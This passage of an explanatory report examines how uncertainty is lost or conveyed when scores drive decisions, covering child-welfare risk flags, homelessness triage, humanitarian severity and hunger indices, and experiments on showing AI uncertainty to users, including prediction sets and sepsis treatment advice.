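| Displayed a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed a score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

In the last two rows, workers who saw a middling score investigated twice as many cases when the true score was higher. They did not know the software was faulty, but they could hear the call and open the original records, which evidently alarmed them. Their judgement seems to have been good. Among the cases they sent for investigation, investigators offered services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

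Call workers found it harder to catch scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct ones. Even at the top, they investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged cases, compared with about 45% of cases overall. Some of this gap is legitimate, since a case that wrongly reached 18 may well have deserved a 16. A later analysis with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), nevertheless found a slight tendency towards automation bias in cases where closing required a supervisor's approval.

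A call worker who is sure the flag is wrong may still send an investigator, because that is easier than asking a supervisor for permission not to, and safer for the worker if the child is later harmed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that cases that should have been flagged were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score workers saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They concluded that the error had no effect on these decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the jump from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced, because if workers would have investigated the same cases even with a low score, the score and the flag can't have contributed much to the jump. Perhaps the cases with the worst errors were more obviously dangerous in other ways, since the errors weren't random. Or introducing the tool may have changed how carefully workers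 read every file.

The fault was also an easy test in one respect, because a careful reader could notice that the score contradicted the file. Most epistemic uncertainty produces no such contradiction. If another reasonable model would have given a child a 9 instead of a 16, a caseworker couldn't tell from the family's records.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that these workers had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less able to recognize when it looks wrong, and less likely to open the records.

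### When the total decides who is eligible

In all these counties, staff could overrule the score, but the rules put different amounts of pressure on them:

| Study | When staff saw the score | What the score required | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiermann and colleagues | After a first decision | Nothing | What staff said, and their decisions |
| Grimon and Mills | Before the team deliberated | Nothing | Investigations, meeting notes and hospital visits |
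| Baron and colleagues | With the case records | Nothing; supervisors kept their discretion | Placements, services and later reports |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | During the meeting | Nothing | Whether and how staff investigated |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | While screening the call | A supervisor's approval to close flagged cases | Investigations and services |

Staff weigh an advisory score alongside other information when they make a decision. A binding score triggers the decision through a rule, such as "8 points or more qualifies". Allegheny's flag falls between the two because it sets a default that staff can override with some effort.

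Homelessness services in many American communities have used a score in a more binding way. The Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) is a short questionnaire about a person's housing history, health and safety. The answers are converted to points, and the total places the person in a band. In the version for single adults, a total of 8 or more meant the person should be assessed for long-term housing with support, 4 to 7 meant an assessment for shorter-term help with rent, and below 4 meant no housing programme. Its designers described it as a first screen, but many communities used the total to match people to housing.

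The total score was a poor basis for triage. Brown, Cummings and colleagues examined records from a Midwestern county in 2018 and found that people's totals were not consistent enough between interviews or between interviewers. The total also didn't significantly predict who would return to homeless services after being housed. The inconsistency is not surprising, because people have to describe their drug use, illnesses and experiences of violence to somebody they may have just met.

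Suppose the cut-off is 8 and a single interview has a standard error of 2 points. Two applicants would average 7 and 9 if each could take the interview many times. Each average is one point, or half a standard error, from the cut-off, so (ignoring rounding) each applicant has about a 31% chance of scoring on the wrong side of it. If the errors are independent, there is a 0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 10% chance that the person with less need qualifies and the person with more need doesn't.

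A caseworker may know that an applicant scored 7 because he didn't want to talk about his drinking, and so doubt the score. If the score is advisory, she can explain this to her colleagues and they can take it into account. If the score decides eligibility, the outcome is the same as if she believed the 7 was exact. To find out whether her doubts can affect the decision, researchers would need to read the eligibility rule as well as question her.

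A caseworker can change the answers that determine a family's risk score. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* reports on a study by Feely of a risk assessment that child-welfare workers complete. In what the article calls the "tight state", some workers manipulated the assessment. Workers also escalated cases of families whom they would probably not have considered at risk on their own judgement. Manipulating the assessment may put a family in the right category, but it makes the score less informative for everyone else, because a manager who later reads it can't tell whether it came from the family's answers or from a worker who had already decided what it should be. A tool that takes its data straight from old records is harder to manipulate, but it can't use what the worker has just learned.

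There are good arguments for binding scores all the same. A city with thousands of homeless people can't hold a meeting to compare every applicant with every other. Discretion can also be unfair. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average risk than another child with a similar risk, and this gap largely disappeared when they had the score. (The estimate is very rough, because some of the groups contained only about two dozen Black children.)

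Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate every child with a high score unless the team gives a reason not to. They argue that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. But a team may investigate for reasons other than the likelihood of removal. A visit could prevent an injury to a child who is unlikely to enter foster care, and the law may require the team to investigate some allegations.

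Grimon and Mills used the data from their trial to estimate what would have happened if the county had followed a stricter rule and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the rule, children would have done no better than they did when teams had the score and made their own decisions. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families.

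The teams closed the reports of some children who scored 20. When the teams did not have the score, these children later suffered far more harm than average, so a rule to investigate them might have helped. When the teams had the score, such children were only slightly worse off than average. Giving teams the score therefore seemed to provide most of the benefit of a mandatory threshold, at least for teams of about five people who had time to talk.

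Housing programmes with too many applicants to discuss every case could discuss only those near the cut-off. A second interview would help a little. In the example, averaging the scores from two independent interviews would cut each applicant's chance of landing on the wrong side of the cut-off from 31% to about 24%. Medical records or a conversation with a shelter worker might help more, because a man who won't discuss his drinking in the first interview may not discuss it in the second.

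## What happens to uncertainty when humanitarian crises are scored and ranked?

Unlike a housing programme, which can interview an applicant again if the first score looks doubtful, an aid agency often can't send a second survey team into a war zone, and may not have been able to send a first. It still has to decide which crises to fund, and many agencies and donors use scores to compare crises. The INFORM Severity Index scores whole crises, while the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) grades districts by how hungry people are.

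### From 31 indicators to one number

INFORM is a partnership of 28 organisations that work on disasters and development. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre is responsible for the method behind its Severity Index, and ACAPS, a group of humanitarian analysts, collects the data. ACAPS's *INFORM Severity Index Data Collection Manual* (2024) describes the method used before a revision in 2026. Analysts look for a recent figure for each of 31 indicators, such as the area of land affected. They score each indicator from 1 to 5 and combine the results into three dimensions: the impact of the crisis, the conditions of the people affected, and the crisis's complexity, meaning whatever makes it harder to resolve. The three dimensions give one score, which puts the crisis in one of five categories.

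ACAPS prints the last calculation as

Severity = Impact (33%) × Conditions (66%) + Complexity (30%).

These weights add up to 129%, so this can't be an ordinary weighted average. The likeliest reading is that the index multiplies impact and conditions, with conditions counting twice, and that the result makes up the other 70% of the score:

Severity = 0.7 × ∛(Impact × Conditions²) + 0.3 × Complexity.

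On INFORM's current ten-point scale, a crisis with a 6 on every dimension would score 6.0. The score should be 6.9 if the true value for conditions were 8, and 5.0 if it were 4.

Errors of this size seem quite possible, because some of the figures are old. ACAPS gives the example of Syrian refugees in Jordan. In mid-2024, its analysts took the number of people in need from a February 2023 report, because the newer dashboard didn't give one. They estimated the severity of those needs from food surveys of early 2023, and rated the reliability of these estimates as low. Both figures belong to the conditions dimension, which counts most towards the score. According to ACAPS's web page on the current version, *INFORM Severity Index*, a long-running crisis can stay in the index even when its data are more than a year old, if other evidence shows that the crisis continues.

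When analysts can't find any figure for an indicator, they leave the cell empty and write down why. If the calculation then averages the remaining indicators, the result is the same as if the missing one had equalled their average. That is a risky assumption when the figure is missing because fighting kept surveyors out.

It is also unclear how far the indicators measure a single thing called severity. Factor analysis estimates a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why many indicators rise and fall together. Across 172 crises from 2019, when the index had 35 indicators, three factors accounted for 46% of the variation and four for 53%. The rest was specific to individual indicators or was noise. A simpler model with 11 indicators fitted reasonably well. In that model, the factor for how a society is governed had the strongest link with overall severity (0.73, where 1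 would be a perfect link), followed by the factor for safety and humanitarian access (0.56).

The official formula doesn't match this pattern, because it gives most weight to people's conditions. But the mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong. Factor analysis finds what the indicators have in common, and badly governed countries may do poorly on many of them whether or not people are starving. To test whether the index is valid, researchers would need a separate measure of suffering, such as death rates. Factor analysis also gives no margin of error for any one crisis.

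INFORM (2026) scored crises from 1 to 5 in its January release. By February, the scale ran to 10, as part of a wider revision that ACAPS says made the scores more precise. A longer scale adds no information about any crisis, so it can't make the scores more precise by itself, though other parts of the revision may have helped.

The June 2026 table from INFORM includes a reliability rating, from "very low" to "very high", beside each crisis's score, category and trend. This gives readers a warning about epistemic uncertainty that KDPI lacks. But the rating doesn't show how wrong a score might be, or in which direction, so a reader who sees 6.0 and "low" can't tell whether the crisis might really be a 5.0 or a 6.9. Sorting the table by score also produces the same ranking whatever the reliability ratings are.

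### An alert at a 12-month high

The Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX), a United Nations data platform, issues alerts based on the index. According to the HDX documentation page *INFORM Severity Index*, a country triggers an alert when its score is above 3 and higher than at any time in the past 12 months. Malawi triggered one in May 2024 with a score of 3.6, and Nigeria did in January 2025 with a score of 4.

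The rule uses only the score, not the reliability rating, so a 3.6 based on last month's surveys triggers the same alert as a 3.6 based on year-old figures.

An alert rule based on record highs will sometimes be triggered by chance. Suppose a country's true severity stays the same for 13 months, well above 3, and each monthly score has an independent random error. Each of the 13 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the latest one has a 1 in 13 chance (about 8%) of triggering a false alert. Over a year, that averages almost one false alert for each such country.

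The real errors are not independent, since analysts carry many figures over from month to month. A false alarm is therefore more likely when they replace an old figure, and its date reflects when the data arrived rather than when the crisis got worse. The rule can also block a justified alert. If one month's score is too high by mistake and nobody corrects it, scores over the next 12 months must exceed it to trigger an alert, and a smaller but genuine deterioration won't.

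These errors do little harm if an alert only prompts somebody to look more closely, as an advisory score does in child protection. They would matter more if alerts triggered funding automatically. ACAPS reports that the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund uses the alerts to support its funding decisions, which leaves room for judgement. The fund also includes the severity index in its own risk index. A low reliability rating can easily get lost when one score is used to calculate another.

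HDX's documentation still gives the threshold as 3 and describes five severity levels, with level 3 as "moderate". On a scale that runs to 10, a 3 would mean a much milder crisis. Unless HDX converts the new scores first, the rule now includes much less serious crises than before.

### How a district gets its hunger phase

In each country, a working group of IPC analysts from the government, the United Nations and aid organisations meets several times a year to grade each area, often a district. The group estimates how many people in the area are in each of five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency, and famine or catastrophe. The IPC calls for urgent action from phase 3 (crisis) upwards.

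An area gets the most severe phase that at least 20% of its people have reached or passed. *Inside the black box*, an analysis of how consistent these assessments are, gives two examples of areas in phase 4. In one, 10% of people are in phase 4 and 10% in phase 5, which together make exactly 20%. In the other, 80% are in phase 4 and 5% in phase 5. The IPC also publishes the number of people in each phase, which readers need to tell these areas apart.

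The groups rely mainly on household surveys. One common indicator measures what kinds of food people eat and how often. Another records whether anyone has gone a whole day and night without eating, and others record how people cope, for example by skipping meals. Each indicator has cut-offs that convert its values into phases. The groups also consider food prices, weather, conflict and aid deliveries.

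Before the meeting, each set of data receives a reliability score for how recent and representative it is. The score usually doesn't help the group decide which evidence to trust, because one survey tends to supply all the indicators for an area, and they share its score. For example, if a survey's food indicator suggests a crisis and its coping indicator doesn't, both have the same reliability score.

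Such conflicts between indicators are common. *Inside the black box* examined 1,849 assessments made in 15 countries between 2019 and 2023. In areas with five indicators where the group put 30% of people in phase 3 or above, the indicators implied figures ranging, on average, from 20% to 67%. Only in a very small fraction of areas did all the indicators point to the same phase.

In 97% of cases, the phase a group chose fell within the range consistent with its indicators. This is a weak test, since the range often covered two or three phases. In areas that groups placed in phase 2, 43% of the indicators pointed to phase 3 or 4. The groups also seemed to weigh the same indicators differently from place to place, and sometimes from one year to the next within one place. They may have had good reasons. For example, a measure based on livestock sales is useless where nobody keeps animals. But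 a donor comparing a phase 3 in one country with a phase 2 in another can't see those reasons.

### Too many districts just below 20%

Many donors suspect that working groups exaggerate hunger to attract money. In *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, Michelson, Lentz and colleagues interviewed more than 20 people who produce or use IPC figures and found this concern was common. If the groups were exaggerating, unusually many areas should have just over 20% of people in phase 3 or above, which is enough to count as a crisis.

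The researchers found the opposite. They took 9,394 assessments from 33 countries, in which groups had mostly rounded the share to the nearest 5%, and fitted a smooth curve to estimate the expected number of areas at each value. There were 46% more areas than expected at 15%, about as many as expected at 20%, 15% fewer at 25%, and 19% fewer at 30%. Unrounded figures clustered below the threshold in a similar way. Nothing about hunger should make 15% so common, so the threshold probably influenced the estimates.

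Michelson and colleagues also compared the groups' figures with the underlying indicators in the 1,849 assessments for which they had both. People whom the groups assessed more than once count each time in these totals:

| Basis of the estimate | People in phase 3 or above |
|---|---|
| Working groups' figures | 226.9 million |
| Average of the indicators in each area | 293.1 million |
| Worst indicator in each area | 488.2 million |

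Measured against the average of the indicators, the groups missed 66.2 million people, more than one in five. Their figures were below that average in 25 of 27 rounds of national assessments.

The larger claim of an undercount is less certain than the pile-up near 20%, because nobody knows the true number of hungry people. The IPC trains its analysts not to simply average the indicators, since they may know that one is misleading in their country or that aid has arrived after the survey. Michelson and colleagues left out each indicator in turn and still found an undercount, so no single indicator explains the result. But if the official cut-offs put too many people in phase 3 on several indicators at once, the average would also be too high. The team recommended reviewing those cut-offs in an earlier evaluation for the IPC, according to a summary from UC Santa Barbara's EDGE Lab.

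Shifts around the 20% threshold, where the evidence is stronger, explain only about 6.5% of the 66.2 million missing people, by the researchers' own rough calculation. They also claim in their manuscript that 46% of areas in phase 2 should probably be in phase 3 or above, which doesn't follow from the data. An excess of 46% at the 15% mark means about 0.46 / 1.46 ≈ 32% of the areas at that mark are surplus. It implies nothing about areas at 5% or 10%, which are also in phase 2.

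### What the working groups do with doubt

The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed more. Where groups had gone above the average, the gap was smaller when disagreement was greater, even though disagreement alone could produce bigger gaps in both directions. The groups therefore seem to notice uncertainty and respond by lowering the figure. They didn't undercount people in phase 4 or above, where the guidance is more straightforward.

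Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks the groups fear being accused of exaggerating. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, she sums up their approach as "when in doubt, they undercount". This fits the data, but the groups meet in private, so no outsider has watched it happen. In Afghanistan, the groups may also have allowed for aid on its way, though the evidence for this was weak. The IPC itself asked for an evaluation of its system in 2021, according to UC Santa Barbara.

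If Baylis is right, analysts account for uncertainty by lowering the number, which then doesn't show how uncertain they were. Suppose a group thinks that an area is equally likely to have 10% or 28% of its people in crisis. The average is 19%, so the area is classified as phase 2, like an area where all the evidence points to 19%. But the first area has an even chance of having already passed the crisis threshold. A quick survey could settle the question, as the further test did for Beth, but the phase doesn't show officials which area needs one.

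Some countries have no usable figure. According to the World Bank, the latest global report on food crises selected 65 countries and territories, but 18 of them had no data on acute hunger or none that met the technical requirements. This was the report's lowest coverage in ten years. A country missing from a ranking may be better off than those at the top, or much worse off.

### Warnings about Somalia

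These findings concern how analysts produce the scores. Officials who receive the scores could still take their flaws into account, or ignore the scores. Lentz and Maxwell (2022), in *How do information problems constrain anticipating, mitigating, and responding to crises?*, brought together six studies with more than 400 interviews with officials, analysts, donors and aid workers.

Their main example, Somalia, suggests that alarming information doesn't always lead straight to action. Before the famine of 2011, governments and donors had about six months' warning but took almost no preventive action. In 2018, a coalition led by the World Bank and the UN's humanitarian office began to pilot a scheme for acting before a crisis peaks, and chose Somalia as the first trial case. By late 2021, two rainy seasons had been very poor, a third was failing in much of the country, and forecasters expected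 poor rain in the following months. Fighting was intense, and world food prices were at a ten-year high. Yet in early December, officials still weren't sure whether this was the time to act. Only about $40 million had gone to early action that year, 4% of a $1 billion humanitarian plan.

The warnings may have displaced uncertainty, but they didn't make officials act in time. Many interviewees described "data confusion". They had too many sources, covering different periods and areas, and spent so long trying to reconcile them that action came late. Some also cited their duty to taxpayers as a reason to wait until they knew how severe a crisis was.

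The delay could also have had causes other than doubt. Somalia was competing with wars in Ethiopia and Yemen for money and attention, and aid workers may not have been able to reach the people at risk. The interviews can't separate these causes. They also can't show whether a score made anyone too certain, because the researchers didn't show officials the same crisis with and without a score, or ask them, for example, how likely it was that an area listed at 15% had really passed 20%.

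Waiting until a crisis is certain can cost more than acting early. Suppose early action costs $10 million and would prevent a crisis that would cost $40 million to deal with. Acting early is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of a crisis is above 25%, even before counting the suffering it prevents. An official who waits until a crisis is more likely than not will often wait too long, much like the participants who sent blankets too late to the alpacas in Peru.

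Before the IPC existed, several agencies assessed the same country separately and reached different conclusions, which slowed the response. A single agreed figure may therefore speed up action, although it also hides the disagreement between agencies.

Planners can also lose uncertainty in their wording. Lentz and Maxwell distinguish a forecast, such as "a 65% chance of famine", from a scenario, in which famine is simply the most likely outcome. Agencies usually plan for the most likely scenario. If the chance of famine were 35%, that scenario would be no famine, though few people would consider a 35% chance negligible. Lentz and Maxwell argue that planners should take very severe outcomes seriously even if they are unlikely.

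Some uncertainty is missing from the official figures because analysts are afraid to report what they find. In South Sudan, analysts told researchers that they had toned down results, and a few had left the people in famine out of an analysis. A dozen or more analyses there showed more people in each successive phase up to phase 4, but none in phase 5. An official who sees that zero cannot tell whether it came from a survey or from political pressure, and no uncertainty interval would account for that pressure.

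### Forecasts from machine learning

Some people whom Lentz and Maxwell interviewed hoped that machine learning could bypass indecision and politics. A model's prediction of a crisis would automatically release money if it exceeded a threshold, as some drought insurance pays out when rainfall falls below a set amount. Such a score is binding, but it can still account for uncertainty. In the $10 million example, the designers could allow for the risk of a false alarm in advance by setting the threshold at a 25% chance of a crisis.

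That works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Several modellers warned that machine learning suits droughts and floods, which have long records, better than rare, complex or fast-changing crises. Conflict, a major cause of hunger, is especially hard to predict. The modellers also worried that agencies would neglect crises with little data.

Even an accurate model can give many false alarms when crises are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 districts will fall into a severe crisis. A model flags 16 of them, but it also flags 49 (5%) of the other 980. Only 16 of the 65 flagged districts, about 25%, will have a crisis. An official who knows only that the model catches 80% of crises could easily believe that a flagged district has an 80% chance of a crisis.

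Officials can't easily correct this mistake from experience. Michelson notes that if an assessment is correct and brings enough aid to avert the crisis, it will look wrong afterwards. The IPC's own projections are also hard to judge. According to the EDGE Lab's summary, they were not systematically higher or lower than later assessments of the same areas. But working groups made those assessments too, so both could be too low by the same amount.

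Few of the modellers in the interviews wanted their forecasts to replace human analysts. They expected analysts to read a forecast alongside other evidence, yet Lentz and Maxwell found that modellers had paid little attention to how analysts could do this. A related problem is that IPC projections, which look 3 to 12 months ahead, depend on assumptions about what drives hunger, and these may stop being true before the next meeting. In an experiment reported in *Developing a monitoring process for IPC Acute Food Insecurity analyses*, Roelvink (2024) asked 18 IPC experts in Malawi to turn their assumptions into numerical thresholds, so that a computer could warn them when a projection no longer held. The results were encouraging, but the experts still found it hard to put their knowledge in technical form. The experiment did not test how they would interpret the error in a model's forecast.

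## Does showing uncertainty beside an AI system's score improve decisions?

Showing people how uncertain an AI system is about each case could help them decide when to follow it and when to use their own judgement. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) noted that machine-learning researchers had only just begun to study whether uncertainty estimates help people in practice. Several experiments have since compared AI predictions shown with and without uncertainty estimates. Some measured people's accuracy, some their reliance on the AI and some their confidence, and a gain in one doesn't imply a gain in the others. For example, people can become more accurate because a display leads them to copy a good system more often, even if they are no better at judging when to doubt it.

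### Will this student pass?

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested most directly whether showing uncertainty improves decisions. The study recruited 445 people online and showed each 40 short descriptions of people from census, credit or school records. For each description, participants chose between two answers, such as pass or fail for a student. One group had no AI prediction, another saw the prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a display of its uncertainty. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and learned whether they had been right.

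The prediction alone made people much more accurate. Adding the uncertainty improved accuracy again, but this gain was only about a quarter as large and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People who saw the uncertainty also had confidence that tracked their accuracy more closely, and they took no longer to decide.

Even so, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw the prediction alone. Participants had the same information as the AI, and almost all of them would have done at least as well by copying it. Seeing the uncertainty may therefore have helped by leading people to overrule the AI less often, rather than by teaching them when to overrule it. Accuracy alone can't show which happened.

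It is also unclear how good the displayed uncertainty was. The researchers estimated uncertainty by running their model on 100 slightly altered copies of each person's record. They then compared the results with the true answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient, using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The score was below about 0.25 when the AI was right and above that when it was wrong.

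Almost any yes-or-no model would show the pattern that Marusich and colleagues treat as evidence of good calibration. A model that picks the likelier answer gives it a probability above 50%, so the squared difference between that probability and the outcome is below 0.5² = 0.25 when the answer is right and above 0.25 when it is wrong. This would be true even of a model that always gave its answers a 99% probability and was right only 76% of the time.

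In a second experiment, with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues compared four displays. Participants saw either a single probability or a distribution of probabilities, drawn either as a needle on a scale or as dots. The researchers expected the distribution to work better, especially when drawn as dots, but accuracy and confidence hardly differed between the displays. This makes sense for a task in which people chose between only two answers and could not gather more information. Every group saw some uncertainty, so the experiment did not retest whether showing uncertainty helps.

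### Guessing rents and naming plants

An earlier, smaller experiment suggests that people may agree with a model more when they see its uncertainty, even if the uncertainty is large. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to guess the monthly rents of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After each guess, participants saw a model's prediction and could revise their answer. Four of the five groups also saw a curve showing the model's uncertainty, which was narrow, wide, lopsided or two-peaked. The final guesses of all four groups were at least as close to the model's prediction as those of the group that saw no curve.

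The evidence is weak. Each group had only about 19 people, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.07). The researchers drew the curves by hand instead of calculating them from the model. They also scored participants against the model's prediction, as if it were the true rent, so they could measure agreement with the model but not accuracy.

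Agreeing with an uncertain prediction isn't always a mistake, either. The two-peaked curve gave very little probability to the predicted rent, which lay between the peaks. But suppose a rent is equally likely to be $1,800 or $2,200. A guess of $2,000 will be wrong by $200. A guess of $1,800 will be exactly right half the time and wrong by $400 the other half, so its average error is also $200. People who moved towards the middle therefore had no reason to expect a larger error.

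Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*. They asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photos by choosing from six labels. Participants first answered alone, then saw the labels ranked by the AI. About half also saw a probability beside each label, with a coloured bar.

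Participants got 36% of the photos right on their own, 52% with the ranked labels, and 57% with both labels and probabilities. The AI's first choice was right for 59%, so on average people would still have done slightly better by always taking it. Scores also varied less from person to person in the group shown probabilities, which would happen if more people were copying the AI.

Confidence hardly differed, at 56% without the probabilities and 58% with them. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 5 percentage points without the probabilities and 1 point with them. Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues suggest that uncertainty information may reduce overconfidence. But the gap was smaller because people got more answers right, not because they were less confident, and the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

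The method also made people look less overconfident than they were. Participants chose a band of confidence, such as 80–99%, and the researchers counted each answer as the lowest value in its band. If they had used the middle of each band, both groups would have appeared overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 points.

For the animal photos, the probabilities lowered the confidence of people who thought they knew animals well and raised the confidence of people who thought they didn't, a difference that the averages don't show. Both changes were probably improvements, because people's ratings of their own knowledge had little to do with how many photos they got right. But none of the participants was necessarily an expert, and a specialist might lose confidence that she ought to keep.

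### When people rely on the AI less

Researchers still know little about whether people respond differently to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* had also pointed out this gap. *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) tested the question with 240 people who predicted health insurance costs with an AI system's help. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced reliance on the AI compared with showing the prediction alone, and aleatoric uncertainty reduced it more.

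We would expect the opposite from someone who weighs estimates by their precision, like the clinician with two estimates of need. Epistemic uncertainty makes the AI's estimate less precise, so a participant should rely on it less. Aleatoric uncertainty affects her guess as much as the AI's, because nobody can predict an accident, so it gives her no reason to favour her own.

Participants who read that a prediction was uncertain because of randomness in the data may have taken this to mean that the data were poor, which would be a good reason to distrust the AI. The right response also depends on how much uncertainty each display showed and how much people had assumed without it.

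Asrzad and colleagues found lower reliance, while McGrath and colleagues reported closer agreement, but neither change necessarily improves decisions. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It gives 70 answers with high confidence, of which 90% are right, and 30 with low confidence, of which 60% are right. A doctor who always follows it will get 63 + 18 = 81 answers right.

Now suppose the system shows its uncertainty, and she uses her own judgement for those 30 questions. If she gets 75% of them right, her total rises to 63 + 22.5 = 85.5. If they are hard for her too and she gets only 50% right, it falls to 63 + 15 = 78. She relies on the AI less in both cases, so a study that measured only reliance would not show whether her decisions had improved.

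Cases that are difficult for an AI system are often difficult for people too, because the same evidence is missing or misleading. A warning of low confidence is therefore useful only if the reader has something better to rely on, such as her own knowledge or a further test.

### Several possible answers

An AI system can also show uncertainty by naming more than one answer. A prediction set is a list of answers designed to include the right one in a stated share of cases, called the coverage rate. In the photo experiment, the AI's first label was correct for 19 of the 32 photos, a coverage rate of 59%. Its first two labels included the correct one for 24 photos (75%), and its first five for 27 (84%). These lists have a fixed length, but most prediction sets get longer when the system is less certain.

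Conformal prediction, a common method for building prediction sets, uses past cases to decide which answers to include. For example, a hospital might take 99 past patients with known diagnoses, none of whom were in the AI's training data. For each patient, it records the probability the AI gave to the correct diagnosis, then sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 15%, the set for a new patient will include every diagnosis to which the AI gives at least 15%.

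If the new patient is like the past ones, the probability that the AI gives to her correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list. It has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, which puts the correct diagnosis in her set. Two patients could get very different sets:

| | Diagnosis A | Diagnosis B | Diagnosis C | Diagnosis D | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
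| First patient | 80% | 12% | 5% | 3% | A |
| Second patient | 40% | 35% | 20% | 5% | A, B, C |

The method's main attraction is that it works even if the AI's probabilities are poorly calibrated. But the 90% is an average over all patients. If the sets include the right diagnosis for 95% of 900 patients with common diseases and 45% of 100 patients with rare ones, the overall rate is still (855 + 45) / 1,000 = 90%. A doctor with a rare case would see the same 90% figure, although the sets miss the right diagnosis for 55% of such patients. The 90% rate may also not hold when a hospital uses the system on a different mix of patients.

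Readers also can't tell from a set why it is long. The second patient's set may contain three diagnoses because her symptoms fit all of them, or because the AI's training data included few people like her.

Whether the list helps depends on what the doctor does next. If a blood test can rule out B and C, she can use the list to decide to order that test. If she has no way to choose among the three and picks one at random, she will be right about 32% of the time, compared with 40% if she takes the AI's first choice. Both figures assume the AI's probabilities are correct.

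### One recommendation or several in sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors often disagree about how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested three forms of AI advice with 228 American critical-care physicians. One form recommended a single treatment, another listed two or three options to consider, and the third listed one to three to avoid. The list of options to consider resembled a prediction set but had no coverage rate.

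Each physician reviewed four to six difficult cases based on real patients and chose from 14 to 16 possible treatments for each. One randomly chosen case came without AI advice. Five sepsis experts who had not seen the AI's advice had rated every treatment beforehand. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if it was among the top-rated treatments for that patient.

| Advice | Optimal decisions by physicians | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
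|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those told what to avoid. Their advantage over physicians given several options could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and so could their advantage over physicians without AI (p = 0.077). The trial therefore doesn't show that any of the three forms of advice improved decisions, though it gives some reason to doubt that a list of alternatives is safer than one answer.

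The advice was poor in these cases. In the records of 6,928 earlier patients, the AI's recommendations had seemed better overall than what the original doctors did, but not in complex cases. The method may partly explain this. For each patient, the AI found 100 similar moments in other patients' treatment, grouped them by what the doctors had done, and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate. Split among 12 possible treatments, the 100 moments average about 8 per treatment, so a single death can change a treatment's death rate by 12 percentage points. A treatment could easily have the lowest rate by luck, for the reason Smith and Winkler gave.

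Physicians shown a single recommendation often followed it only partly. When the advice was poor, they chose a treatment next to the recommended one on the grid of fluids and vasopressors in 38.8% of cases, compared with 25.5% for physicians without AI. These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think a surprising recommendation made physicians re-examine the patient and then adjust their plan. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reconsider, and five of them had been shown a single recommendation.

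This explanation is plausible, but the trial used only six cases. If the best treatments in those cases happened to lie next to the AI's poor recommendations, a partial move would have worked well for that reason alone.

Physicians who saw several options were less discerning. They chose a listed treatment in 38.5% of cases, compared with 15.6% for physicians without AI, and the increase was about the same whether the list was good or poor. A list conveys uncertainty about which option is right, but a reader can easily assume that one of them must be. Showing the coverage rate, which is how often such lists contain the right answer, might have warned physicians against this assumption, though the trial did not test this.

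### What physicians say they want

Some physicians disliked having to choose between very different options. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Six of the 158 people who left comments expressed this kind of confusion or discomfort, five of them in the group that saw options to consider. Others may have felt the same without writing it down.

A physician who feels uneasy about choosing between two treatments that are about equally good may have understood the situation correctly, so this discomfort doesn't show that the display failed. The experts gave their highest rating to as many as four treatments for one patient. The list may still have taken attention that physicians needed for the patient, as the researchers suggest, but physicians in this group made about as many optimal decisions as those without AI.

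Interviews and walkthroughs can show how clinicians might use a display, but they are poor evidence that it improves care. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians talked through complex sepsis cases while using several AI interfaces. One interface let a physician select a treatment plan and see both the estimated risk that the patient would later need a second-line drug and how often similar patients had received the same plan. The researchers also interviewed six intensive-care teams. Clinicians valued information that suited the decision they were making and added to what they already knew.

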